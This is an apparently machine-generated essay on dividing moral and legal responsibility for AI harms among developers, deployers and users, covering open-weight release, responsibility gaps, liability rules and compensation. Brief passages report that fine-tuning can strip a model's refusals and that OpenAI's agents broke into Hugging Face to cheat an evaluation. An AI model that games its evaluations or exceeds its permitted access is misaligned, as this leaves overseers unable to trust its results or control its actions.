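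The fraudsters are fully to blame for the thefts. The developer is also to blame, because it left out a precaution that it knew about and could easily afford. Blaming one doesn't reduce the blame on the other. Compensation, however, has to be divided, because the victim of a $1,000 theft should get back $1,000 in total.

Safety engineers independently reached a similar view. Singhal cites an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, under which designers should anticipate "reasonably foreseeable misuse" arising from predictable human behaviour. What counts as reasonable also changes with what is possible. Miller observes that judges at the early modern Olympic Games decided sprint races by eye, but once photo-finish cameras were available, a responsible judge had to use one. Account monitoring may be undergoing a similar change, since a company that skips it now has less excuse than one that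 skipped it when the tools barely existed.

The poisoner's case and the fraudsters' case differ in what each developer could have known and done. The users in both cases freely chose to do harm, so if that choice were enough to clear a developer, it would clear both.

### Open-weight release

Suppose a developer releases an open model, also called an open-weight model, and a year later a stranger retrains it to remove its refusals and sells it to fraudsters as a service. The stranger has no account for the developer to close, and the developer can't see the traffic, repair the copies or recall them.

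The developer has a real defence, because other people removed the safeguards and set up the service. At the time of the frauds, the developer had no more power to stop them than anyone else. By Singhal's criteria, it had almost no ability left to intervene.

But the developer gave up that ability deliberately, on a date it chose. People don't usually accept a lack of control as an excuse when someone knowingly brought it about. We blame a drunk driver who can't brake in time for the earlier decision to drink and then drive. Publishing a model is not reckless in the same way and is often good, so the comparison shows only that we should examine the decision to release it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers makes new decisions about it every day, and can be newly at fault each day it neglects them. Its responsibility for an open model depends almost entirely on what it knew and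 did before the release.

The developer should know that trained refusals may not last. Singhal describes an experiment in which further training on a narrow set of insecure computer code led GPT-4o to give malicious advice in response to unrelated questions. The people in the example above removed the refusals deliberately, which is presumably easier than doing so by accident. So a developer can't rely much on refusals as a precaution when it releases a model openly. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data should count for more, since someone else would have to find that material and train the model on it.

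Miller argues that values built into an object can outlast the people who put them there, because old bridges and old software are hard to replace. In 2016, for example, computers from the 1970s still controlled the American nuclear arsenal. The argument applies especially strongly to open models. They are easier to replace in one respect, since honest users can download a better version in an hour. But a correction reaches only users who want it, and fraudsters will keep the old version if it suits them.

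The effects of making a capable model freely available also go beyond individual misuses. *On Guns and other Devices*, an essay on the philosophy of technology, remarks that a society in which guns circulate freely differs from one that controls them strictly. Likewise, once a capable model is freely available, banks and schools have to assume that anyone may have it and pay to prepare for attacks, even if nobody attacks them.

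None of this makes open release wrong. Outside researchers can study an open model closely, and a clinic can run one on its own computers without sending patients' questions to another company. For many abilities, open release adds little danger. The moral difference is roughly that an open developer owes more care before release and can owe less afterwards, while a developer that keeps control has a continuing duty to use that control. Anyone who retrains the model or rents it out takes on their own responsibilities. The stranger in the example is far more to blame than the original developer, and might be the only one to blame if the release added little to what fraudsters could already do.

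### Moving the blame to users

Critics of the neutral-tool argument often suspect the motives of the people who make it. Heyndels notes that developers can claim neutrality to avoid responsibility for the bad consequences of their technologies. The IEET essay says the thesis is a great comfort to inventors because it seems to absolve them. Miller adds that weapons companies and dealers use the argument this way. Miller also argues that it can do damage before a technology harms anyone, because engineers who think of their work as neutral leave moral questions to the users. Albert Speer, the Nazi armaments minister, later admitted that he had exploited this attitude in technicians.

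This objection is to claims of neutrality, but it also applies to claims about context. A company that no longer feels able to call its model neutral can say that safety depends on deployment, and add a clause to its terms of use making customers responsible for using the model properly. The chatbot firm in the running example can pass a similar clause on to the clinic, and the clinic can ask patients to accept one by ticking a box. Each clause is partly true, but the patient, who has the least information, ends up accepting the most responsibility.

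A developer's motive for appealing to context doesn't make its claim false, and people can also shift blame onto the model. A user may say that the chatbot told him to do it. A developer may say that its model "went rogue", a phrase Singhal dislikes because it presents a gap in human judgement as something the machine did. A better response to the objection is to examine what else a company does when it appeals to context. If risk depends on the deployment, deployers need to know how the model fails, when it changes and which uses the developer never tested. A developer that supplies this information is sharing the work, while one that tells customers to test everything and then replaces the model without notice is using context as an excuse.

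Singhal proposes a stronger remedy for developers that keep their training practices closed. They would be accountable for every reported effect of their model unless they could show that the model didn't cause it. This would stop them from blaming users, but it goes too far. The assistant in the grapefruit case contributed to the poisoning, so its developer would be accountable for a harm that no amount of openness or care would have prevented.

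### What 272 experts think

A large survey of specialists should show whether talk of context has persuaded them that users should bear the responsibility. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. This one ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. It covered 24 types of risk, from privacy violations to weapons, and the experts rated only the types they knew about.

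The experts rated seven kinds of party from 1 to 5 on their vulnerability to each risk and their responsibility for addressing it. Users and affected members of the public had median vulnerability ratings of 4 to 5 across nearly all the risks, but the experts gave both groups at most moderate responsibility. Developers of general-purpose models received median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 across nearly all the risks, and so did governments, regulators and standards bodies across most of them. One participant compared AI to social media, where individuals are responsible for what they share but the platforms are "the best point of intervention".

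Saeri and colleagues asked experts who should address each risk, and defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. The ratings therefore mostly measure who should act, not who is to blame for past harm. An expert could give users a 2 for addressing fraud and still think that a fraudster deserves all the blame for a theft. The seven categories did not separate malicious users from others, so a rating for "AI user" had to cover both criminals and ordinary users. The study also did not ask separately who could act and who should, so a high rating for developers may partly reflect their money and expertise.

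The report is also not quite consistent about users. Saeri and colleagues write in the discussion that the experts gave deployers, infrastructure providers and users "moderate to high" responsibility across many risks, which is higher than the results suggest. The order of the groups is clearer than the exact level of responsibility given to users. Most of the experts were specialists in AI risk, some had volunteered, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues accept that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, so more data would not necessarily settle them.

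Still, the result is evidence against the idea that experts use context to excuse developers. It also suggests a moral hazard problem, where the parties best able to reduce a risk may do too little because they do not suffer the harm. How serious this is depends on whether the developer eventually faces consequences for harm to other people.

### Harm to others in company filings

American securities law gives some indirect evidence on that question. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Harm to outsiders belongs in these filings only if it could also hurt the company. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Two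 language models sorted the incidents and filings by type of risk, using the same 24 types as the Delphi study, and a human coder who checked samples mostly agreed with them.

For 1,901 incidents, a company that had provided or deployed the system had filings from both before and after the incident. The researchers counted a risk as undisclosed if its type was missing from both the filings in force when the incident began and the company's next regular filing, and the company had not reported the incident in between.

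| Incidents | Share with an undisclosed type of risk |
|---|---|
| All matched incidents | 50% |
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 33% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 42% |
| Social system harms, such as disinformation and concentration of power | 98% |
| Incidents that harmed individuals or organisations | 41% |
| Incidents that harmed groups of people | 53% |
| Incidents that harmed society | 78% |

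The filings therefore covered 67% of system failures and 2% of social system harms. The undisclosed share of system failures fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. For social system harms, the undisclosed share was 99% before 2024 and has been 96% since.

Most of the fraud incidents involved misuse, as when criminals ran deepfake advertisements on Facebook. Allmendinger and colleagues expected companies to disclose this risk more often than they did. They suggest that victims bear the losses and companies seldom do, partly because the law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. That fits the worry that a user's misuse clears the company in practice, whatever morality requires. But 42% is below the average for all incidents, and companies disclosed the risk of cyberattacks and weapons about as well as they disclosed system failures. Misuse by itself doesn't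 seem to keep a risk out of the filings. How widely the harm is spread seems to matter more, perhaps because a person who has lost money can sue or complain, while no one person can sue because news has become less reliable.

This is discouraging for third parties, though the evidence is less direct than it seems because the study did not separate them from users. In one incident, Google's Gemini chatbot told a user, a student, to die. In another, independent Turkish news outlets, which were third parties, lost 60–80% of their traffic after Google changed its search algorithms. Google's parent company had disclosed the type of risk in the first case but not in the second. The figures for groups and society probably include many third parties, but nobody has counted them.

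Filings also don't measure how careful a company is, since a company may work hard against scams without mentioning them to investors, or mention them every year and do nothing. Allmendinger and colleagues could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so they couldn't tell whether a company that disclosed nothing had left out a cost or had none to report. The results depend somewhat on how strictly one matches incidents to filings. The undisclosed share would have been 26% if a warning about any AI harm had counted. The data also leave out private companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any registered company except Google's parent, Alphabet.

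The study does not assess who deserves blame for any of these incidents, but it does give a reason not to rely on developers' self-interest to protect the public. When companies did change their behaviour, Allmendinger and colleagues usually attribute the change to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. For example, Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, and Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its self-driving cars after an accident in 2023.

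### The case for holding users responsible

There is a good case against treating users as background conditions, as the arguments so far may seem to do. In deliberate misuse, the user is the only person who knows the purpose and the only one who can abandon it without anyone else losing anything. Even Latour allows that one participant in a shared action can be its prime mover. Treating a fraudster mainly as a foreseeable event in a developer's risk assessment means no longer seeing him as someone who could have acted differently.

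If developers were held liable for everything their users did, they would protect themselves by refusing more requests and watching everyone more closely. Much of that burden would fall on honest people, like the security specialists who found that Fable's restrictions got in the way of their work. Punishing fraudsters puts the burden on the people who chose to do harm. It also gives anyone who expects to go to prison for fraud a reason not to commit it with any model, including a downloaded one that its developer no longer controls.

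Users can also be at fault without malice. An accountant who sends a client a model's tax advice without reading it has the training to check it and is paid to do so. It would be odd to blame only the developer for an error that the accountant could have found in five minutes. The patient with the new tablets, by contrast, had no warning and no means of checking. A user's responsibility, like a developer's, depends on what they know and can do.

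This is a strong case for holding users responsible, but it doesn't show that the developer is blameless. Punishing a fraudster also does little for the victim if the fraudster is abroad, is anonymous or has already spent the money.

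## Dividing responsibility among many contributors

The cyclist whom the clinic's patient hit may not know whom to blame, whereas a fraud victim knows that the fraudster is to blame even if nobody can find him. The model developer, the chatbot firm, the clinic and the patient all contributed to the accident, and none of them meant any harm. Some philosophers think that nobody may be to blame in a case like this, while others think that everyone involved bears some responsibility. The cyclist has medical bills whichever view is right, so courts and lawmakers also need a way to divide the loss.

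### Why nobody may be to blame

Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which applied two of the usual conditions for blame to machines that learn. A person is to blame only if they knew the relevant facts (the knowledge condition) and could freely choose between alternatives based on them (the control condition).

An ordinary machine's operating manual helps to show who meets these conditions. It describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control over it. Even without a written manual, people know what to expect from a candle. Someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

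A manufacturer cannot write an accurate manual for a machine whose behaviour changes after the sale. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records how hard each kind of ground was to cross and steers by those records. If it drives into a hole, the operator can point out that no human gave that command. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover acted on what it had learned on Mars. Matthias thought that society would have to face such gaps, because giving up learning machines was not a realistic option. (A language model usually keeps the same parameters after release, unlike the rover, but its developer still can't predict every answer.)

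Another of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but as a result it raises more false alarms, which can do healthy people great emotional and financial harm. Requiring an expert to check every result would defeat the program's purpose. Matthias concludes that the programmer is not to blame if everyone clearly knows the machine's limitations beforehand.

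That proviso matters in the clinic example because neither the clinic nor the patient knew that the assistant sometimes ran without its medical model. If the chatbot firm knew, or should have known, there is no responsibility gap. One exists only if the firm tested the assistant with reasonable care and still could not have discovered that the fallback and the sixty-word limit would together remove a warning.

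Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, concludes that it would be unethical to use autonomous weapons in war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The more autonomous the aircraft is, the less fair it seems to hold its programmers or the commanding officer responsible, and it is hard to see how anyone could hold the aircraft itself responsible. But Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, partly because grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

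Sparrow's argument is about whether to use a machine at all, and a clinic could apply a milder version of it. Before offering the assistant, the clinic could ask who would answer for an injury, and decline the product if nobody would.

Some of Sparrow's critics agree that someone must be responsible but think armies can arrange this. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would distribute responsibility through the chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". The head of the chatbot firm could sign something similar. Signing seems a good way to create a duty to explain and to pay, but it is less clear that it can make anyone blameworthy.

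### The case against a gap

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, denies that autonomous AI necessarily creates a responsibility gap. It argues that people can be responsible for a harm if they helped to cause it, made their own considered decision and had the relevant knowledge, even if they could not control what happened afterwards. The chapter's example is a driver with epilepsy who knew the risk and decided to drive, then lost control of the car during a seizure and seriously injured a cyclist.

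A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knows that it may kill civilians, and the owner of a self-driving car knows that it may hit someone. Neither can predict when or where this will happen, but the possible kinds of accident are limited and familiar.

This convincingly answers the control condition, but the knowledge condition still applies, and the chapter accepts that there may be a gap in responsibility when nobody could or should have foreseen the consequences. The clinic's patient also injured a cyclist while driving, but unlike the driver with epilepsy, she felt well and had no warning, so the argument does not make her responsible. It applies better to the clinic and the chatbot firm, which both knew that medical chatbots sometimes give bad answers. The chapter's general advice to look first at the user seems less convincing, because the occupant of a self-driving car can foresee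 a crash but can do little to make one less likely, other than stay out of the car.

The chapter also argues that a gap would not necessarily be a moral problem. Engineers can often stop a fault from recurring without blaming anyone, and people can honour a victim in other ways, as they do at a funeral. But neither would pay the cyclist's medical bills, so if nobody is to blame, the cyclist needs a rule for compensation that does not depend on blame.

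### Too many people to answer

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. He is writing about answerability, a duty to explain and justify one's conduct, especially to the people one has harmed. He holds that someone is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong.

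The model for this is the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver took every reasonable care, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and some assurance that he took care. The account may be very short, and he escapes blame if it shows that he was careful, but he still has to give it.

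Kiener also considers crashes with more than one contributor. Suppose an engineer, Carol, and a car owner, Dan, each make a blameless choice, and either choice would have been enough to cause a crash. Kiener holds both fully answerable, because the existence of another cause excuses neither of them. Now suppose Carol's software speeds up at an apparent gap in the fog, Dan's new tyres grip badly in the wet, and the crash would not have happened without both choices. Kiener again holds both answerable for the whole crash. The size of a person's contribution may affect how strong their duty to answer is, but not whether they have one. Only someone whose action would have caused the crash if another had not caused it first can say it was not their doing, because their action played no actual part.

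On this view, many people owe the cyclist an answer. The patient does, because drivers are obliged to avoid collisions. So do the clinic, the chatbot firm's employees who set up the fallback and the word limit, and probably some of the model developer's staff. Kiener and Matthias differ less than it first appears, because both could say that nobody deserves blame if everyone was careful. Kiener expects critics to object that a gap in blame is still a responsibility gap, and replies that they need to explain why blame is necessary once there is a fair way to get answers. One possible explanation is that blame matters when an answer reveals carelessness, and Kiener allows for that.

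An abundance of responsible people also causes a practical problem, because the cyclist can't question everyone who worked on the assistant, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that someone can volunteer, which removes the unfairness of being singled out. Before any injuries happen, the chatbot firm could name a person to answer for them.

Even with a volunteer, it may be unclear whose words the patient relied on. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr notes that people who state something normally commit themselves to its truth and owe the listener an apology or excuse if it is false. Löhr argues that nobody behind a chatbot has made that commitment, and that we should either broaden the idea of responsibility to include the chatbot or accept that its output is not really speech. The clinic could avoid this choice by telling patients that it takes responsibility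 for the assistant's answers as it does for a leaflet, though it might then want to review the answers more carefully.

In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) draws on the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Iris Marion Young to argue that people share a responsibility to look for problems together and make sure that someone has the task of solving them. Buddeberg is less interested in dividing responsibility after a harm. A shared duty to look for problems might help in cases like the clinic's, where nobody had the job of checking the word limit against the placement of warnings. However, it does not determine who should pay the cyclist, and people can easily neglect a duty that belongs to everyone.

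### Hilbert's five layers of intention

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026), published in PNAS in October, offers a way to sort the contributors. Hilbert, who has given expert testimony in lawsuits about social media algorithms and AI, argues that every machine learning system starts from a goal that humans chose, and that people add further intentions at each later stage. An output combines all these intentions, even when nobody intended that particular output. The table lists Hilbert's five layers and adds the clinic example.

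| Layer | Who acts, according to Hilbert | What they decide | In the clinic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investors and developers | What training rewards | The developer rewards fluent, cautious answers |
| 1. Training and alignment | Developers | The data, the model's design and the feedback that shapes its behaviour | The generic model learns to put warnings last |
| 2. Deployment | Providers and deployers | Instructions, safeguards, audience and warnings | The chatbot firm adds the fallback and the word limit, and the clinic offers the assistant to patients |
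| 3. Use | Users | What to ask for, and for what purpose | The patient asks about her tablets |
| 4. Duty of care | Users and operators | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | The clinic watches for problems, and the patient decides whether to drive |

Parties at the first two layers are responsible for the system's basic capabilities, tendencies and known ways of failing. Those at the deployment layer are responsible for the choice of application and audience, and for any missing safeguards or misleading promises. Users are responsible for their instructions, for heeding warnings and for deliberate harm. Responsibility at the last layer is the least clear. Hilbert's table assigns the duty of care after deployment to users and operators, but in the text Hilbert also expects companies to watch for harm and compensate people quickly if they release products in order to learn from their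 failures. The text seems right, since a patient can notice her own drowsiness but not a pattern across a thousand patients.

Hilbert uses a die to explain degrees of responsibility. The maker of a one-sided die knows how it will land, while the maker of a fair six-sided die chooses the odds but not the result of any roll. If rolling the same number five times in a row causes damage, the maker did not choose that sequence but did choose a die that could produce it. A clear warning might shift responsibility to the person who keeps rolling. A language model is like a die with astronomically many sides. The developer sets its odds through training, so the question of fault is about that choice of odds rather than the particular answer.

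Hilbert puts the chance of five identical rolls at 0.01%, which is about right for one number picked in advance. The chance for any number is 1 in 1,296, or about 0.08%, so about 770 in a million sets of five rolls would cause damage. A company selling dice on that scale could not call the damage unforeseeable, although it could not predict which customers would suffer it. The comparison works less well for unmeasured harms, because a developer cannot list a language model's possible outputs the way a manufacturer can list the sides of a die.

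To turn the layers into a judgement, Hilbert asks three questions about each party.

1. Attribution: was the relevant decision this party's own, and how specific was its intention? A party that aimed at the harm is more culpable than one that knew it would happen, which in turn is more culpable than one that was reckless or negligent about it.
2. Causation: did the decision contribute to the harm, was that kind of harm foreseeable, and would a reasonable alternative have reduced it?
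3. Apportionment: what share of the responsibility follows from the other two answers?

In the clinic example, the chatbot firm chose both the fallback and the word limit. Both contributed to the injury, and the firm could have shown a notice or exempted warnings from the limit, so it would probably receive the largest share of responsibility. The developer might receive a smaller share if it knew that its customers often shorten answers. The clinic asked to be told about fallbacks, so its share should be small or zero, and the patient's should be zero. The questions give a sensible ranking of the parties but not percentages, so two judges who agreed on every fact could still disagree about whether the developer's share is 10% or 30%.

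### Does the chain of intention ever break?

Hilbert claims that the chain of human intention behind an AI system is never broken, "only more or less attenuated". The one exception would be a system that rewrote its own objective and kept nothing traceable to a human choice. Hilbert says no such system exists. If one model trains another, the chain gets longer, but a person still gave the first model its instructions.

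In a weak sense, an unbroken chain of human intention lies behind nearly every machine. Somebody decided to build Matthias's rover and chose how it would learn. Matthias never denied that, but he argued that the builders could not predict or control what the rover later did. A responsibility gap can therefore exist even when the chain is unbroken, because the chain may lead back to someone who took every reasonable care and could not have foreseen the harm.

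The claim also requires that intending a goal makes someone answerable for how a machine pursues it. Hilbert cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense for people to say that they do not intend the means they take to their chosen ends, but her point is about means that people take themselves. A manager who tells a courier to arrive by noon does not intend the courier to run a red light. If the manager knows that the courier has run red lights to meet earlier deadlines and sets another tight one, the manager shares the blame if the courier does it again, but still does not intend the offence.

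Hilbert's example of the break-in at Hugging Face fits the same pattern. The agents were trying to get a high score, but OpenAI wanted to measure accurately how well its models could hack. Cheating made the measurement useless, so the break-in was hardly a means to OpenAI's goal. The warning signs OpenAI had already seen explain its responsibility more easily.

One of Hilbert's other comparisons supports the framework better. A parent who lends a car to a fifteen-year-old for driving lessons may be liable for poor teaching, poor supervision or handing over the keys at all, even without intending any particular mistake. Hilbert also says that liability requires only that someone's decisions made a *category* of harm foreseeable, so in practice foreseeability decides most of the hard cases. Tracing intentions is still useful because it identifies people to question and makes it harder for a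 company to blame the machine.

### Splitting a loss of $100,000

Compensation, unlike answerability, has to be divided. Suppose a victim loses $100,000 and a court finds the developer 50% responsible, the deployer 30% and the user 20%. If the deployer is insolvent, the amount the victim recovers depends on whether the victim or the other two parties must bear the deployer's $30,000 share.

| Rule | Developer pays | Deployer pays | User pays | Victim receives |
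|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party pays only its own share | $50,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with the developer covering the missing share | $80,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with the others splitting the missing share | $71,429 | $0 | $28,571 | $100,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $100,000 from the developer, which is then left to recover what it can from the others. In the last row, the remaining parties split the deployer's unpaid $30,000 in proportion to their responsibility, 5 to 2.

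The rule is attractive when the victim is a third party. The cyclist had no say in which chatbot firm used the model, while the developer accepted that firm as a customer and could have asked whether it was insured. The main objection is that a party with a small share may have to pay for everyone. If the developer in the example could not be made to pay either, the user would owe $100,000 despite having only 20% of the responsibility. A bank might tolerate that, but it would ruin most individuals. A legislature could reduce the unfairness by applying the rule only to businesses, or only to parties whose share is above some minimum.

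Hilbert would use joint and several liability where several parties' choices produced a single harm that nobody can separate into parts, such as the cyclist's broken leg. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) suggest the rule for things that are harmful whatever the context, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which they want every party in the production chain to have a reason to prevent. The harm from bad advice about tablets depends heavily on context, so their suggestion would not cover the cyclist, but Hilbert's would. Hilbert's seems the better test for compensation, because a victim's need to recover the whole loss doesn't depend on how the harm arose.

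Joint liability fails too if none of the parties can pay. A proposal published by Lawfare addresses catastrophes too expensive for any one company, citing an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. It would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for whatever the responsible company could not cover, much as state guaranty associations have other insurers help cover the claims of one that fails. The companies would then have a reason to watch one another. They would also sometimes pay for a rival's carelessness, which will seem unfair to a careful company that had no power to inspect the rival's work.

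Hilbert points to existing schemes for cases in which nobody can prove who contributed what. American law on contaminated land makes each polluter liable and leaves the polluter to show that its share is smaller. A tax on each vaccine dose pays for a compensation fund, and about 60% of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. Nuclear operators pay into a common insurance pool. A fund like this could pay the cyclist within months even if there were a true responsibility gap. However, it would do little to encourage care unless companies with worse records paid more into it.

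### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply?

Economists often start from prevention instead of fault. Under the least-cost avoider rule, the law places liability on the party that could prevent a harm most cheaply and effectively. Suppose an AI system causes $1,000,000 of harm a year. The deployer could prevent 50% of the harm with a check that costs $50,000 a year, and the developer could prevent 60% with a filter that costs $200,000.

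| Precaution | Harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's check alone | $500,000 | $50,000 | $450,000 |
| Developer's filter alone | $600,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Both, if they fail independently | $800,000 | $250,000 | $550,000 |
| Both, if the filter catches everything the check does | $600,000 | $250,000 | $350,000 |

A court that had to name one party would choose the deployer. But the check leaves $500,000 of harm, and adding a filter that fails independently of the check would cost $200,000 and prevent 60% of that harm, or $300,000. Society is $100,000 better off with both than with the check alone, so naming only the deployer would be a mistake.

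The last row shows how much the benefit of using both safeguards depends on the filter and the check being independent. If the filter catches everything that the check would catch, the check adds nothing, and using both is worse than using either alone. The filter is worth adding to the check only if it stops more than 40% of the harm that the check misses. If the deployer builds its check on the developer's model, the two safeguards may miss much of the same harm, which could keep the filter below 40%.

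The cheapest avoider can also change with the number of customers. If a second deployer uses the model and faces the same risk, a check by each deployer has a combined net benefit of $900,000, while a single filter by the developer that protects both has a net benefit of $1,000,000. The developer is then the better choice. This assumes that the filter works equally well for both deployers. A context-based account gives some reason to doubt that, because a filter tuned for a clinic might block half of what a pharmacology student needs.

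Real cases rarely come with figures like these. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a user who relies on plausible but false medical information. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, a platform that spread the information could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Curl and Rozenshtein expect reasonable people to disagree about which precaution would have been cheapest. As a starting point, they suggest holding developers and deployers responsible for unpredictable failures such as invented facts, and users responsible for intentional misuse.

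This is a sensible presumption, but for misuse it can conflict with the prevention figures. A fraudster is the least-cost avoider in theory, but if the law can't reach him, the party that can close his account may be the least-cost avoider among those who will respond to liability. The calculation also treats precautions as fixed, but firms may change what they do once they know which of them is liable.

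### The case for professional users

The least-cost avoider rule can favour developers, as Solowey argued in *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* (2024), an article for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government. Solowey objected to a US Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable when people used their tools to break securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

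Solowey's best example is a brokerage or investment firm using a general-purpose model. The firm knows what it is using the model for and what rules govern its industry, and it often has a compliance department. The developer would have to guard against every possible violation by every customer. If the developer were liable, regulators and investors would also tend to pursue it because it has more money, and it would regularly pay for what others had done. Solowey cites the economist Tyler Cowen's view that full liability for every output would probably bankrupt AI providers.

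The article acknowledges a counterargument from the law professor Richard Epstein, who writes that legal rules should keep administrative costs low as well as create good incentives. Always holding the provider liable would save courts from having to work out who was at fault. Solowey thinks the worse incentives would outweigh this saving, and adds that the bill conflicts with existing law. For example, private securities fraud claims generally require an intent to deceive, but the bill would have treated the provider as having the required state of mind.

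The argument is strong for firms with specialist staff, and it fits a context-based account because it gives the duty to the party that understands the context. It is weaker for private individuals. Solowey says that paying for legal advice about one known activity will usually cost less than building a compliance programme for every possible violation. But one programme can serve every user. If 100,000 people each needed $200 worth of advice, the total would be $20 million, and a provider could build quite a good programme for that. The bill, as Solowey describes it, also did not impose full liability, because providers could defend themselves by taking reasonable steps, although the article reports that the chair of the securities regulator read it as strict liability.

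Medicine is a mixed case. The clinic is a professional user with its own experts, and it is much more able than the developer to know that some of its patients will drive to work. But the failure that injured the cyclist happened inside the chatbot firm's software, where the clinic could not see it. A compliance department that can check an answer against the rules of its profession still has no way to check for an undisclosed change of model.

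### Shares computed from agents' records

The percentages in the apportionment example came from an imaginary court. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes computing such percentages from records of what AI agents did. The proposal is for systems in which an agent combines tools and skills from several suppliers, where each tool or skill may have passed its own safety review.

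They define a party's causal contribution as a difference between two probabilities:

contribution = probability of the harm given what happened − probability of the harm if this party's decisions had been neutral

They then multiply the contribution by 1 if the party could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm and by 0 if it could not. A party that didn't foresee the harm still gets a 1 if a reasonably informed party in the same role would have. Each party's share is proportional to the result. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions, such as regulators and standards bodies, that had the power to prevent or absorb the harm and didn't use it. This is an attempt to close the responsibility gap by definition, since the shares always add up to 1.

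As a demonstration, Hu and colleagues trained monitors to predict from the early steps of an agent's work whether it would fail. The monitors did much better than chance on four benchmarks. In one example, an agent made a badly aimed search about a quarter of the way through a web task, and the monitor linked this state to a 51% risk of failure. About 40% of the way through, the agent left for an outside search engine, which the monitor linked to a 43% risk. Hu and colleagues trace the bad search to a skill developer who had not limited what the skill should retrieve, and the detour to a platform operator who had not restricted where the agent could go. They give the end user almost no responsibility because nobody had told the user about the risk.

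The numbers in this example are forecasts of failure, not measures of anyone's contribution. A monitor can show that agents often fail after leaving for a search engine without showing whether a restriction would have helped. Hu and colleagues themselves linked each warning sign to a party, and they accept that decisions about foreseeability, authority and obligation need human judgement. They also describe the contribution formula as a theoretical anchor that investigators could approximate, such as by replaying a run with one component changed.

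In Kiener's examples, when Carol's choice and Dan's choice would each have caused the crash alone, neutralising either one leaves the probability of a crash at 100%. The formula therefore counts both contributions as zero and assigns all responsibility to institutions. Most people would find this hard to accept if Carol and Dan had both been careless.

The clinic example has nearly the opposite problem. Suppose the chance of an accident was 2%, but would have been 0.1% if any one of the developer, the chatbot firm or the clinic had made one different decision. Each then has the same contribution of 1.9 percentage points, so any difference between their shares depends on foreseeability. If only the chatbot firm could have foreseen the problem, it bears all the responsibility that doesn't go to institutions. If a court decides that the developer could have foreseen it too, the firm bears only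 half of that amount. This yes-or-no judgement can't be read from a log. The formula also doesn't determine how much responsibility goes to institutions, because it defines their share as the remainder.

Hu and colleagues consider two objections: that keeping such records would be expensive, which would favour large companies, and that people with different values will never agree on how to weigh the different kinds of responsibility. They reply that a lack of trust is holding agents back more than the cost of records would, and that it is better to disagree about the weights openly. The reply about weights is reasonable, but it means that part of the calculation is a negotiation. The records themselves may be more useful than the formula. An entry showing that the generic model had answered the patient, and that the software had cut the answer off before the warning, would help the cyclist's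 lawyer whether or not anyone turned it into a percentage.

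## When only one party must meet a safety standard

Making one party liable as the least-cost avoider may lead the others to do less about safety. If the law holds only the chatbot firm responsible for the safety of its health assistant, the model developer may leave more of the safety work to that firm. The same could happen under a policy of regulating the uses of AI and leaving general-purpose models alone, which seems to follow naturally from a context-based account.

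*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this policy mathematically as a game in which each party does what is best for itself given what it expects the others to do. In this model, a weak safety standard for the downstream firm alone can make the final product less safe than no standard at all.

### The moves and the payoffs

In the game, a developer makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist, like the chatbot firm, adapts it for one market.

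1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two firms agree that the developer will receive a fraction δ of the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to a safety level β0.
4. The specialist brings the product to a level β1, which cannot be lower than β0.
5. The product goes on sale and the firms share the revenue.

Either firm can walk away, and then both earn nothing. In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the firms invest in, and revenue is r times the final level of safety. The payoffs are:

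developer: δrβ1 − c0β0²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ1 − c1(β1 − β0)²

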